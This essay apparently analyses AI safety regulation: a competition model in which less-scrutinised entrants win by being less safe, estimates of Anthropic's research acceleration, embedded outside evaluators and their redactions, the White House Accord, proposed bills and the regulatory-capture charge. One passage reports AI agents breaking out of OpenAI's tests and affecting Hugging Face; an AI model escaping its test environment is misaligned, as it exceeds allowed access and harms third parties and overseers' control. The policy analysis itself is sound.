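Suppose the best-performing answer to a question scores 1 and the safest scores 0. The incumbent labels 90 percent of its examples 1 and 10 percent 0. Even with unlimited data, its model outputs 0.9, which is 0.1 below the best-performing answer. The error, measured as the square of that difference, is 0.01.

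In the simplest version, the entrant faces no safety limit, so it labels everything with 1. Its only error comes from having too few examples and is proportional to N^(−0.34), where N is the number of examples and 0.34 is an estimate from real language models. Ignoring a constant, the entrant catches up when N^(−0.34) equals the incumbent's error.

| Incumbent's examples labelled for safety | Incumbent's error with unlimited data | Examples the entrant needs |
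|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 45 million |
| 10% | 0.01 | 760,000 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 13,000 |

The absolute numbers mean little because the constant is missing, but each time the incumbent doubles its share of safety examples, the entrant needs only about 1/59 as much data.

If the incumbent has limited data, the entrant's advantage appears in stages. At first, when the incumbent's data grows tenfold, the entrant needs ten times as much data too. Later it needs only about 5.6 times as much, and eventually it needs no more, because extra data cannot remove the error that the incumbent's safety examples cause.

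The entrant's advantage shrinks if it has a safety limit too. The entrant's and incumbent's limits lead to different errors even with unlimited data. Each time the gap between those errors halves, the entrant needs about 8 times as much data, or about 15 times when the gap is small. If the limits were the same, no finite amount of data would let the entrant catch up with an incumbent that has unlimited data.

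In the model, closer scrutiny of dominant companies makes it easier for others to enter, and these entrants, which face less scrutiny, compete by being less safe. The model therefore gives a reason to expect challengers, but not safer ones, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom for safety".

The result assumes that safety reduces performance. If the two goals matched perfectly, the entrant would gain nothing, and they overlap at least partly, since preference training made language models both more polite and more popular. The model also assumes that users ignore safety, and it counts resources only in training examples, although a real developer must pay for computing power and staff as well. It covers entry but not survival, and an entrant that grew might attract the same scrutiny and lose its advantage.

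The assumption that newcomers face less scrutiny is fairly realistic, because the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to developers of the most advanced AI models. The failing grades of Mistral and xAI are also consistent with the theoretical model, though both companies may have had other reasons to neglect safety.

### Which conditions from the earlier cases hold for AI

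Suppliers could sell the same crash sensor to every carmaker and the same ground-proximity warning system to every airline. Some AI safety products can work this way, since an evaluator can run one test on several companies' models. Training methods change the model itself, so only the developer of a closed model can apply them to it. But developers can copy published methods, so suppliers are less necessary.

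The hazard is harder to measure in AI than in aviation. A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height above the ground, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will deceive its developer. Even the speed of progress is hard to measure. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated about twice as fast but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Their main benchmark gave 1.9. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

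In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. There, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. If a law imposed new duties at a factor of two, companies and regulators could argue indefinitely over whether those duties applied.

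Aviation engineers had frequent crashes to learn from, and AI developers now have accidents to study too. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) mentions AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests and hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Basu reports that by the end of September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This fits the pattern that companies learn mainly from their own accidents. But nobody can learn by trial and error from the worst disasters that people fear from AI.

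Outsiders can examine an AI model, as they could examine Linux, if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a similar gap for hacking skills.

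Outsiders can therefore study models nearly as strong as the ones the public uses. They still cannot examine the leading companies' own models without permission, and some of the strongest are unreleased. A safeguard that works on an open model may fail on a closed one trained differently.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give some outsiders that permission. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's staff had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and office space. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent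 chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive details.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose the removals, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

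Anthropic's reason for withholding information may be sound, since helping rivals move faster could make AI more dangerous. But withholding it also protects the company's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered. ICI left the locations out of its accident reports so that other companies could learn from the rest. By contrast, most of METR's best evidence stays inside Anthropic, so other researchers have to trust METR's judgement.

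Karpf predicted before the arrangement began that it would fail. Banks have supervisors working inside them because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Without such requirements and fines, he argues, evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

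METR's first results do not support the comparison. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and its findings cast doubt on the company's public account from August. But the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size. No law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Another evaluator cannot repeat an assessment if the evidence is secret.

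In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

OpenAI had already been in a dispute over contact with METR. On 9 October it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, but the researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied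 that talking to METR was part of the job. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can break a confidentiality policy while trying to inform an evaluator. Outsiders cannot judge whether the policy was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly without seeing the evidence. Under either account, the company decides how its employees may speak to the people who assess it, and a law protecting such communication would reduce this problem.

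### Voluntary deadlines and proposed laws

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

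The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits.

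Anyone could check whether a company has hired an auditor, but a company can meet the deadline without making any model safer. The FAA's terrain-warning rule, by contrast, set a performance standard. The Accord is closer to Responsible Care because members of both set their own targets, but the Accord provides for outside auditors from the start.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

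| Proposal | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to answering Karpf, because its evaluators would work for the government. Its liability rule would also give companies a reason to prevent accidents, if they had enough money to pay for the damage. The MONITOR Act's approval process could delay small developers more than large ones, as approval did for makers of new medical devices.

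Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. METR's benchmark estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at its earlier pace. At that rate, its models would improve by another three years' worth of progress at the earlier pace before most of the law applied.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks used the term for the legislation Amodei outlined in November. Trent writes that slowing the "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also objects to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules, but draws the opposite conclusion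 from Sacks and considers it foolish to have none.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' model shows how the charge could be true even if Amodei is sincere. Holding every company to the same safety standard would protect the incumbent by removing the entrant's advantage, but it would also end the race to the bottom. Amodei's proposal for outside testing covers only models above a threshold of computing power, so small developers would be exempt. It would burden companies just above the threshold most, since a safety audit takes a larger share of a smaller company's budget.

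A rule can enrich an established company and still reduce harm, as the treaty on CFCs did. But governments relied on the CFC makers for advice about substitutes. A regulator that can test AI models itself would depend less on what the leading developers tell it.

American rules will have limited force over Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Raschka estimates that Chinese models are about three months behind American ones, though the comparison covered only public models and the true gap may be longer. Waiting 60 to 90 days could use up most of that three-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down as well, so Amodei's plan also includes safety talks with China and continued limits on exports.
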